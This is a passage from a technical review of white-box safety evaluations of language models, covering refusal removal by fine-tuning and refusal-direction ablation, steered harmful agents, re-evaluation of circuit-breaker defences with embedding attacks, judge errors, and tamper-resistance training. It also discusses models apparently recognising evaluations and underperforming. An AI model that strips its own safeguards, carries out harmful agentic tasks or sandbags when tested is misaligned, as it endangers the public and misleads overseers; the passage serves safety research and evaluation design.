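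The two subjects may have differed because most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which could do little for cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches.

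These results influenced the release in two ways. First, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's internal rules in either subject, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold. Second, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with other open-weight models and judged that releasing it would add little to what attackers already had.

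The evidence for that second judgement is stronger. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably understated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss would add. But their estimate of what gpt-oss could do may be too low, because they used fairly small datasets and simple tools and did no additional pretraining. In cybersecurity, two other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points, which suggests that the estimate was near the limit for the tools they had. More attempts would still have raised it. By extrapolation, gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each, which is feasible for an attacker who searches public code offline.

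Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the comparison while their combined gains cross the threshold.

### The safety gap

OpenAI's method requires a large budget and private data. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper version that anyone can run on an open-weight model. They define

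effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate,

and the safety gap is the increase in this number when a tester removes the model's safeguards. Accuracy is the score on WMDP. To measure it even when the model would refuse, the toolkit compares the probabilities of the four answer letters and picks the highest. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly harmful questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the model answers, as judged by StrongREJECT.

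Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, by fine-tuning on harmless conversations, and by removing the refusal direction. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. In the main results, on biology questions for the Llama models, the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95% and their accuracy hardly changed.

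The gap grew with model size because the formula includes accuracy, which was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest. If removal raised compliance from 4% to 95% in both, the gap would be 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. The larger model's refusals would be no weaker, but removing them would expose more knowledge. An evaluator who tested only the original models would miss this, since 4% compliance gives scores of 0.02 for the small model and 0.03 for the large one.

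The absolute values can overstate a model's dangerous capability. A model that complied with every request but knew none of the answers would score about 0.25 by guessing. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as the harmless ones in WMDP. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones.

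Fine-tuning a model to remove refusal usually made its answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while removing the refusal direction had little effect on them. This damage didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores. A tester who relied on fine-tuning alone might therefore underestimate how useful the model would be to an attacker with a better method.

### Agents without refusals

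Answering questions is a limited test of what a model can do, because models increasingly work as agents that use software tools to complete tasks. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale removed the refusal direction from a model in a simple agent and found that the agent could complete harmful tasks such as bribing officials.

*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to four families of open-weight models with different architectures. The unaltered models refused 29% to 85% of tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools. After steering, they refused 0% to 3%. The steered gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI had tested 16 months earlier, completed 73% of the harmful tasks.

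The models largely kept their general knowledge, tool-calling accuracy and knowledge of hazardous procedures. Three of the four families also remained as resistant as before to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. An attacker could therefore have a harmful agent that others would still find hard to hijack.

A low refusal rate doesn't imply a high completion rate, because an agent can fail at a task without refusing it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) prints a version of the AgentHarm refusal judge that counts a run as refused if any of the model's messages is a refusal, but doesn't count messages about missing information or technical faults. Since gpt-oss-120b refused at most 3% of tasks, most of the 27% it didn't complete were probably beyond its ability, at least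 with the tools it had. The 73% completion rate also doesn't measure the effect of steering, since an unsteered model may complete many of the tasks that it doesn't refuse.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a much looser connection between the refusal direction and what agents do. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched versions with and without tools. They used 20 fixed rules to detect unsafe tool calls, such as a request for protected patient data. Even without tampering, the five models made an unsafe call on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in plain chat.

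The researchers then removed the refusal direction and measured refusals in chat. In a separate experiment with tools, they restored the component along that direction to its level in chat and counted the unsafe tool calls this prevented.

| Model | Chat refusals, original | Chat refusals, direction removed | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring it | Prevented because the model called no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
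| Qwen 3 14B | 78% | 94% | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 68% | 33% | 34% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 100% | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 59% | 13% | 9% |

Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often, the opposite of what Siu and colleagues found in their four families. Restoring it prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction affects whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

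Their choice of direction probably explains part of the conflict. They used the layer where the average activations for harmful and benign requests differed most, and in all five models that layer was more than 80% of the way through the model. Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last fifth of the layers and rejected any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. Only Command R's direction passes the second test, and Command R also had the largest fall in refusals.

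A poor edit can mislead an evaluator by making a model look less capable. On harmful requests with tools, removing the refusal direction from Qwen cut unsafe calls from 46% to 23.5%, mainly because the model called tools less often. An evaluator who assumed that the edit had removed all refusals might have taken 23.5% as Qwen's worst case, although the unedited model made unsafe calls about twice as often.

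David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, found similar problems when they compared four official models with altered versions that other people had published. The agents had to find and verify security flaws in 30 small, authorised tasks. The altered Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs and the official model in 0.7%. This gap may not come from safety training hiding the model's ability, because the researchers saw no refusals in the official model's runs and the altered model also did better at ordinary coding. Whoever altered it may have changed more than its refusals.

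The other families give even less support for treating an altered model as the original without its refusals. The altered Qwen 2.5 Coder succeeded less often than the official one (2.0% versus 5.3%), and an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B couldn't follow the tool-use format. A tester who wants to estimate K should therefore try several ways of removing refusals, test the unaltered model too, and use the highest score.

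### Developers' own versions without refusals

A cleaner option for developers is to train a "helpful-only" version, which learns to be useful but not to refuse, instead of training a model to refuse and then undoing that training. Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only version of o3 to approximate the most anyone could get from the closed model through jailbreaks, including by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

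In 2026, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. According to the model's system card, this version remained well below the capability needed, and the fully trained version refused. The low capability would still offer protection if someone defeated the refusals. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes an influence-campaign evaluation that also used a helpful-only version.

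Removing refusals doesn't reveal a model's full capability if it underperforms for some other reason, such as recognising that it is being tested. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. This had only modest effects on the model's behaviour, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching.

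White-box access lets testers check whether a model underperforms when it is being tested. They can find a direction in the activations that separates tests from ordinary use, subtract it while the model runs, and see whether the score rises. This form of steering has the same weaknesses as removing refusals. A badly chosen direction may do nothing or damage the model, and one that overlaps with the refusal direction may also change how often the model refuses, so testers would have to work out which change raised the score. An unchanged score is only weak evidence that the test measured the model's full capability.

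### The EU's code of practice

Regulators have begun to expect evaluations of this kind. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

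The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "model elicitation" as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities and tendencies so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". In risk assessment, the chapter's references to a model generally include the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. The chapter defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming.

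The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise under-elicitation and deception, and match what likely misusers could do. Fine-tuning is one example of such elicitation. A company could meet the last requirement by assuming OpenAI's imagined attacker, who has expertise and a budget of millions, but it could also choose a weaker attacker and get a lower score.

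According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, next-token scores, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. This access would be enough for most of the white-box tests in the earlier sections. Signatories don't need outside evaluators if they have already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if they can't find any after reasonable efforts.

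This requires a well-supported estimate of what "can likely be attained", not an upper bound, and what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation will change as methods improve.

### What capability leaves unmeasured

Critics can object that this approach measures what a model could do but not how hard a given safeguard is to defeat. Two closed models might each complete 60% of harmful tasks once their refusals are gone, while a tester might need ten minutes to jailbreak one and seven hours to jailbreak the other, the range that Davies reported for successive tests of some systems. Both models would get the same score on the capability test, so a developer who had made that improvement would get no credit for it.

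This objection is weak for open-weight models whose refusals anyone can remove in minutes, because how well those refusals withstand prompts makes little difference to a determined attacker. That robustness may still matter to the many people who use the original models.

The objection is much stronger for closed models, and it grows as models become more capable. A low score without refusals can be enough to justify a release, and it helped justify releasing gpt-oss. But once a model is over the threshold, further capability tests can't show that it is safe to offer, and the developer has to show that the safeguards will hold. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in 2025. With open weights, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out, the developer can't filter what users type or cut off their access. The only safeguards left are those that survive tampering,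 such as removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

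## Whether the white-box search is too weak or too strong

A white-box number can be misleading if the tester tampers badly, because the safeguard can then appear to survive. It can also be misleading if a change to the model's internals is so powerful that it supplies the harmful text itself and would succeed against any model. The best-documented case of a weak search involves a defence called circuit breaking.

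### Circuit breakers and their re-evaluation

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted a defence that didn't depend on recognising particular attacks. Every successful attack ends with the model writing harmful text, so they trained models to disrupt the activations that accompany such text. For a harmful passage, let h be the original model's activation and h′ the activation of the model in training. The training minimises

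max(0, cosine of the angle between h and h′),

which is zero once the two vectors are at least at right angles. If h is (3, 4), then an h′ of (4, 3) gives a loss of 0.96 and an h′ of (4, −3) gives zero. On harmless passages, a second loss penalises any distance between h and h′, so that ordinary answers stay the same. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, it should break off or lapse into nonsense.

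The defence seemed to work even against attackers with white-box access. The table gives some of the success rates Zou and colleagues reported on HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

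They included the embedding attack to represent worst-case assumptions about an attacker. A reader who took its result as a cautious estimate would have concluded that prompts could break the protected Llama model on about one request in ten.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that the embedding attack was at fault. It was very sensitive to step size, so they replaced ordinary gradient descent with the sign rule described earlier, which moves every number by the same amount. The original search also started from a row of the letter "x", and the models often went back to writing "x" after producing the affirmative opening. Starting from an ordinary sentence about following instructions solved this. They also had the model write a reply after every five steps of the search, for 20 replies per request, and counted the attack as successful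 if any of them was harmful.

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes together added about 42 percentage points on each model without using more compute. Schwinn and Geisler did not report them separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also did no further tuning, so the original figures seem even less likely to be the limit of what free vectors could do.

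### One reply or twenty

The other half of the rise came from counting 20 replies instead of one. This is reasonable for a worst-case estimate, since a real attacker can also try again. But it changes the quantity measured, so the figure directly comparable with the original 15.7% is 57.2%, not 100%.

A fair comparison would also give the unattacked model 20 replies. The protected Mistral model answered 4.9% of plain requests harmfully on a single try. If each request had the same 4.9% chance on every try, at least one of 20 independent tries would succeed for 63% of requests. If instead 4.9% of requests always worked and the rest never did, the figure would stay at 4.9%. The single-try average is consistent with both cases, and Schwinn and Geisler did not run the 20-reply comparison.

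Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how far this can distort a ranking. They examined a published comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The first attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B and drew 50 replies to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier study of the same model, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the methods scored below 83%.

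### The precedent in image classification

Researchers had already made a series of false claims that image classifiers were robust to attack. In a typical attack, the attacker uses gradients to find small changes to an image that make the classifier mislabel it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. The harmful changes still existed, and attacks designed to get around the useless gradient could find them.

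*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can make a gradient search fail. It can include a step with no usable gradient, add randomness so that the gradient differs on every run, or pass the image through a network so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. Circuit breaking may do none of these, since changing the optimiser and starting text was enough to overcome much of its apparent resistance. But the inference was mistaken in the same way, because a failed gradient search was taken as evidence that there was no attack to find.

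This history produced some simple tests of whether an attack is working. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), it is a strong warning sign when black-box attacks defeat a defence and white-box attacks do not. The circuit breaker results showed a mild form of this. On the protected Mistral model, PAIR, which only sends text, had a success rate of 23.3%, compared with 15.7% for the embedding attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to check that many small steps beat a single step, and that success rises as the attacker is allowed larger changes, eventually reaching 100%.

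The last check exposed a flawed evaluation of an image defence called AI-Guardian. According to *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), the defence's developers claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by twice its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can replace the image with any other, so the attack used in the evaluation must have been broken. Passing such checks does not prove that a defence is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that some defences hide their gradients without showing any of the usual signs.

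Schwinn and Geisler were also suspicious of the circuit-breaker results, because an unlimited attack should reach a 100% success rate. They recommend the embedding attack as a "sanity check" on claims of robustness. But their attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. If a competent unlimited attack does so on every model, we can learn little about any one model from its success.

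### When the attacker supplies the answer

An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a different one. The equivalent for a language model is answer-forcing, in which the attacker's vectors encode the harmful text and the model only outputs it.

The capacity for this is large. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, which found that one position's activations can dictate about 100 tokens, used random strings as targets, so the models could not have known the answers. It also gives a rule for longer attacks. If the attacker controls a positions and the same vectors must produce n different outputs for n different inputs, the longest output they can dictate is about

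κ × a / n tokens,

where κ depends on the model. In the models tested, κ ranged from 24 to 128 and tended to be higher in those with longer activation vectors.

Later work with a larger model went much further. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate input vector to each text and left the model unchanged. With the fitted vector in front, Llama 3.1 8B predicted at least 99% of the tokens in passages of up to 1,568 tokens, longer than many complete answers. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, which it could not have memorised. For random words the limit was 792 tokens, because the model could no longer use its knowledge of English.

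Whether an attack forces answers in practice depends on its target. The usual embedding attack aims only for an affirmative opening, which doesn't describe how to carry out the harmful request, so any correct details that follow must come from the model. The risk of forcing an answer is much greater when the target is a complete harmful answer, as in the latent attacks that Sheshadri and colleagues built for safety training. It is also greater in multiple-choice tests, where the whole answer is one letter.

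### Separating the model's knowledge from the attacker's

The most direct protection is the universal attack described earlier, tested on requests that played no part in the search. The rule above shows why it helps. With κ = 100 and 20 free vectors, an attacker could dictate about 2,000 tokens for a single request but only 20 tokens for each of 100 requests. (This extrapolates well beyond the experiments, which went up to eight outputs at once.)

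Even so, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, doubt that held-out questions settle the matter. They consider a prompt attack that raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55% with a prefix of 100 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the prefix could hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

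Encoding the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits, so the prefix had room for all of them.

The prefix may have had room for the answers without containing them. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so any further information about answers had to come from the model itself. In a further test, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy to find a prefix. Putting this prefix before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can carry answers into a model, although a prefix that made the model better at multiple-choice tests would have the same effect.

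Two of their other findings matter more for test design. First, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the TOFU facts about invented authors, on some questions about those authors. Its accuracy also rose on held-back questions, whose answers it should not have been able to work out. The held-back questions evidently shared patterns with the others. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays largely passed the same kind of control, so the problem lies in particular question sets. Second, the score depended on the answer format. With the attack prefix, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when choosing a letter but only 26.3% when writing the answer out.

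A tester can also check whether text alone has the same effect as the internal change. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a version of GCG that searches for a suffix whose activations match those of a steered model. For a vector that made the model answer in German, the suffix reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. For a vector that removed refusal, the suffix succeeded when judged by the absence of refusal phrases, but only partly when judged by the stricter HarmBench classifier. When such a suffix works, the tester has a real jailbreak, so the white-box search was not too strong in that case. A failure is less informative, because the text search may have missed a suffix that works.

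### Accuracy under attack

An internal change can also be too strong and damage the model, as an excessive margin did in tests by Piras and colleagues. A limit on lost general ability, like TamperBench's, doesn't show whether the model's answers to harmful requests are correct. This is hard to test because marking the answers requires rare expertise and correct answers are dangerous to publish.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, attacked the models, and marked the answers against the known solutions. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

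jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy.

Accuracy after the attack covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

The tax varied widely between methods. PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 91%, which implies a fall from 93.9% to about 8%. Filling the prompt with many example answers reduced accuracy only slightly, as did fine-tuning, the only form of tampering in the study. The fine-tuning used correct questions and answers from the forbidden subject, which may have helped to preserve accuracy. A method's success rate did not predict its tax well. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got answers to over 99% of reworded mathematics questions that the model would normally refuse, while accuracy fell by up to 26%.

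These results suggest that comparing tampering and prompt attacks by success rate alone may understate how much they differ in the usefulness of their outputs for causing harm. But the jailbreak tax seems to be shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires difficult reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, which mainly tests recall.

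Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger models. The choice of jailbreaks probably explains much of the disagreement, since 19 of the 28 in the newer study hide the request in a cipher, and more capable models decode ciphers better. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best. They tested only Claude models and did not test tampering. In a preliminary trial on an agent task, some of the same jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40%.

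A worst-case estimate should use the lowest jailbreak tax rather than the average, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak that degrades the model's answers least. Both studies found some jailbreaks that degraded them very little.

The cost of tampering also depends on the method, as the earlier comparison of fine-tuning with removing the refusal direction showed.

### Errors by the judge

Most studies rely on a judge instead of known answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of its mistakes as a formula. If α is the true share of harmful answers, then on average

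reported success rate = t × α + f × (1 − α),

where t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose that half of the answers from two models are truly harmful. On the first model the judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16, and on the second t = 0.90 and f = 0.30. It is right 80% of the time on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

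Such errors can also change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success fell to last place after correction for false alarms. That attack draws a very large number of replies and keeps the most harmful-looking one. Agreement among several judges helped little because they often made the same mistake, but collecting several flagged replies for each request did help. If each flagged reply has an even chance of being harmful, one gives 50% confidence that the model has failed, and five independent ones give 97%.

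Human checks in that study covered only prompt attacks, and its limitations section names circuit breakers as a likely source of further error, since models with that defence may write strange, meaningless text. Schwinn and Geisler read some of the replies in their own study. They found one wrongly flagged reply in a sample of 20, though other replies to the same request had truly succeeded, and three missed successes among 20 replies the judge had marked harmless. Based on this small sample, judge errors do not seem to explain their result.

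### What a report needs to state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks for a precise account of what the attacker may do, all the attack's settings, and a plot of attack success against the size of the permitted change. Chouldechova and colleagues also ask for the exact rule for counting a success, the judge's error rates for each model and attack, and a check that the requests are harmful. Of ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics in one published set, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to limit and disclose how much information an attack can put into the model, and to test for the same knowledge in several answer formats.

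The re-evaluation of circuit breakers supplies many of the details needed to interpret its 100%:

| What to state | Schwinn and Geisler's re-evaluation |
|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Input vectors, with no size limit |
| Requests per attack | One |
| Replies counted per request | 20, with the single-reply result given separately |
| Result of 20 replies without an attack | Not reported |
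| Settings of the search | Described, with code |
| Success as the search continues | Not reported |
| Same attack on models without the defence | 100% on three models |
| Errors by the judge | Two samples of 20 replies checked by hand |
| Accuracy of the harmful answers | Not reported |

Two of the gaps would take little work to fill. The 20 replies came from successive stages of the search, so the judge's verdicts on them already show how success varies with the number of steps. Sending each plain request 20 times takes far less computing than the attack. Measuring accuracy takes more work, but a developer could train a protected model to refuse mathematics, as Nikolić and colleagues did, and then grade the answers the attack elicits.

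## What white-box tests show about safety training

A developer who sees a white-box attack succeed will want to know what the safety training had changed in the model. The training may have removed a harmful capability, so that the weights no longer support it. It may have suppressed the capability, which then remains in the weights although no prompt brings it out. Or it may only have made certain prompts fail while other wordings still work. Each possibility predicts different test results:

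| What the training did | Prompts nobody has tried before | Edits that teach nothing about the subject | Fine-tuning on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made certain prompts fail | Some work | Some work | Works quickly |
| Suppressed the capability | Fail | Some work | Works quickly |
| Removed the capability | Fail | Fail | Works as slowly as teaching a model that never had it |

The edits in the third column include removing the refusal direction and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. If either brings back hazardous knowledge, the safety training had not removed it. Failure to recover the knowledge is weaker evidence, because a better edit might have succeeded.

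### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training puts a white-box attack inside the training itself. It is a contest between two players. An inner search looks for a change δ to the activations that causes harm, and an outer step then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well in spite of it. As before, f stands for the layers up to the attacked one and g for the rest. If x is a harmful request and y a refusal, the outer step solves

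minimise, over θ, the sum over requests of L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where the loss L is low when the model gives the intended text a high probability. The two steps alternate throughout training.

Casper and three co-authors used an untargeted inner search in a separate 2024 paper on unforeseen failures. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted one. With ỹ standing for a harmful answer and the length of δ at most ε, the two searches are:

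- untargeted: maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over δ
- targeted: minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ

The untargeted search pushes the model in any direction away from refusal, even towards gibberish, so it needs no examples of harmful answers. The targeted search needs them, but it trains the model against the failure the developer wants to prevent. In a direct comparison, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

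The earlier two-number example shows what the outer step can achieve. The harmful request's activation (1, 2) gave z = 3 × 1 − 4 × 2 + 3 = −2, and the best perturbation of length 0.5 raised the probability of compliance from 0.12 to 0.62. If the outer step lowers the constant from 3 to −1, the same attack raises the probability to only 0.03, while a harmless request with the activation (3, 1) still gets an answer with probability 0.98. But a perturbation of length 2 raises the probability of compliance with the harmful request to 0.98. The training protected the model against perturbations of the size used in training, but an attacker who can change activations can use larger ones.

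Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted version mainly against prompts. The table gives the prompts' success rates on Llama 3 8B Instruct as released, after further refusal training, and after refusal training under both embedding and latent attacks.

| Test | As released | Refusal training | Refusal training under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
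| Forced opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example answers with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The training used none of these attacks, so the resistance to internal changes carried over to text attacks. The table doesn't show the effects of the latent attacks and the embedding attacks separately.

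The latent method also took much less compute than R2D2, its main rival at the time, which trains a model against GCG suffixes and has to search for new ones as the model changes. On Llama 2 7B Chat, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as plain refusal training, while the latent method needed 9 times as many. The gap in processor hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as the latent method. The latent method did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure.

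These results are from 2024, and stronger prompt attacks have since appeared. Even at the time, the researchers could jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand.

A second experiment comes closer to a worst-case test, because the experimenters knew the worst prompt. They took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase, and tried to remove this behaviour without using the phrase. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one phrase, the score was −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 when that training included latent attacks. The search for these attacks had targeted harmful answers of the same general kind, which probably helped.

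The evidence that unlearning removes knowledge is weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, with and without latent attacks, then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two excerpts. Retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost score in models unlearned without latent attacks and 59.9% in those unlearned with them. Two excerpts could hardly contain that much knowledge, so most of what the models recovered must have stayed in their weights.

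Later methods vary the inner search. ReFAT removes the refusal direction during training, and Deep-Refusal removes it at randomly chosen layers and positions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, object that such searches find one vector at a time and mostly produce plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also lead to role-play, code or answers in other languages. Their search looks for several vectors at once and rewards effects that are large and different from one another. Two effects of length 1 score 2 if they are at right angles but 1.41 if they point the same way. They report that this improves resistance to a range of prompt attacks.

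### TamperBench

The TamperBench study by Hossain and colleagues, the broadest comparison of tampering so far, includes latent adversarial training among its defences. It tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a published defence. Of the nine attacks, six used fine-tuning on harmful data, two used fine-tuning on harmless data, and one was an embedding attack.

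The search covered 40 settings per attack and kept the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without added defences all scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search made Qwen 3 8B look more harmful by badly damaging the model, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

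Fine-tuning the models to respond to a jailbreak prompt, as Murphy and colleagues had done with closed models, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, although Schwinn and Geisler had reported 100% success with an embedding attack under a looser rule for counting successes. An evaluator who ran only the embedding attack would have badly underestimated how vulnerable these models were to fine-tuning.

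Being larger did not protect Llama 3 70B Instruct from harmful LoRA fine-tuning. In a smaller trial, it scored 0.93 after the fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

Three published defences (circuit breakers, ReFAT and latent adversarial training) did not reduce harmfulness after tampering. A fourth, CRL, reduced it after fine-tuning on harmless data (to 0.26 on average, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model) but not after fine-tuning on harmful data. Only TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness, by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap arose because the TAR model often failed to answer with a letter as instructed. Even when a language model graded the answers by content, the score rose only to 24%.

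TamperBench's limit does not penalise capability loss caused by the defence, because it compares each tampered model with the same model just before tampering, when the defence has already done its damage. This loss may also explain some of TAR's apparent resistance, since a less capable model gives less specific and less convincing harmful answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models each. Under malicious attacks, four defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but those models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attack.

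### Grading a defence with the attack it was trained on

TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced in 2024, applies the two-player idea to the weights. Let A(θ) be the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack on the weights θ. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set it out, the training solves

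minimise, over θ, the average over simulated attacks of L_refuse(A(θ)) + λ × L_keep(θ).

The first term is low if the model still prefers refusals after the attack. The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

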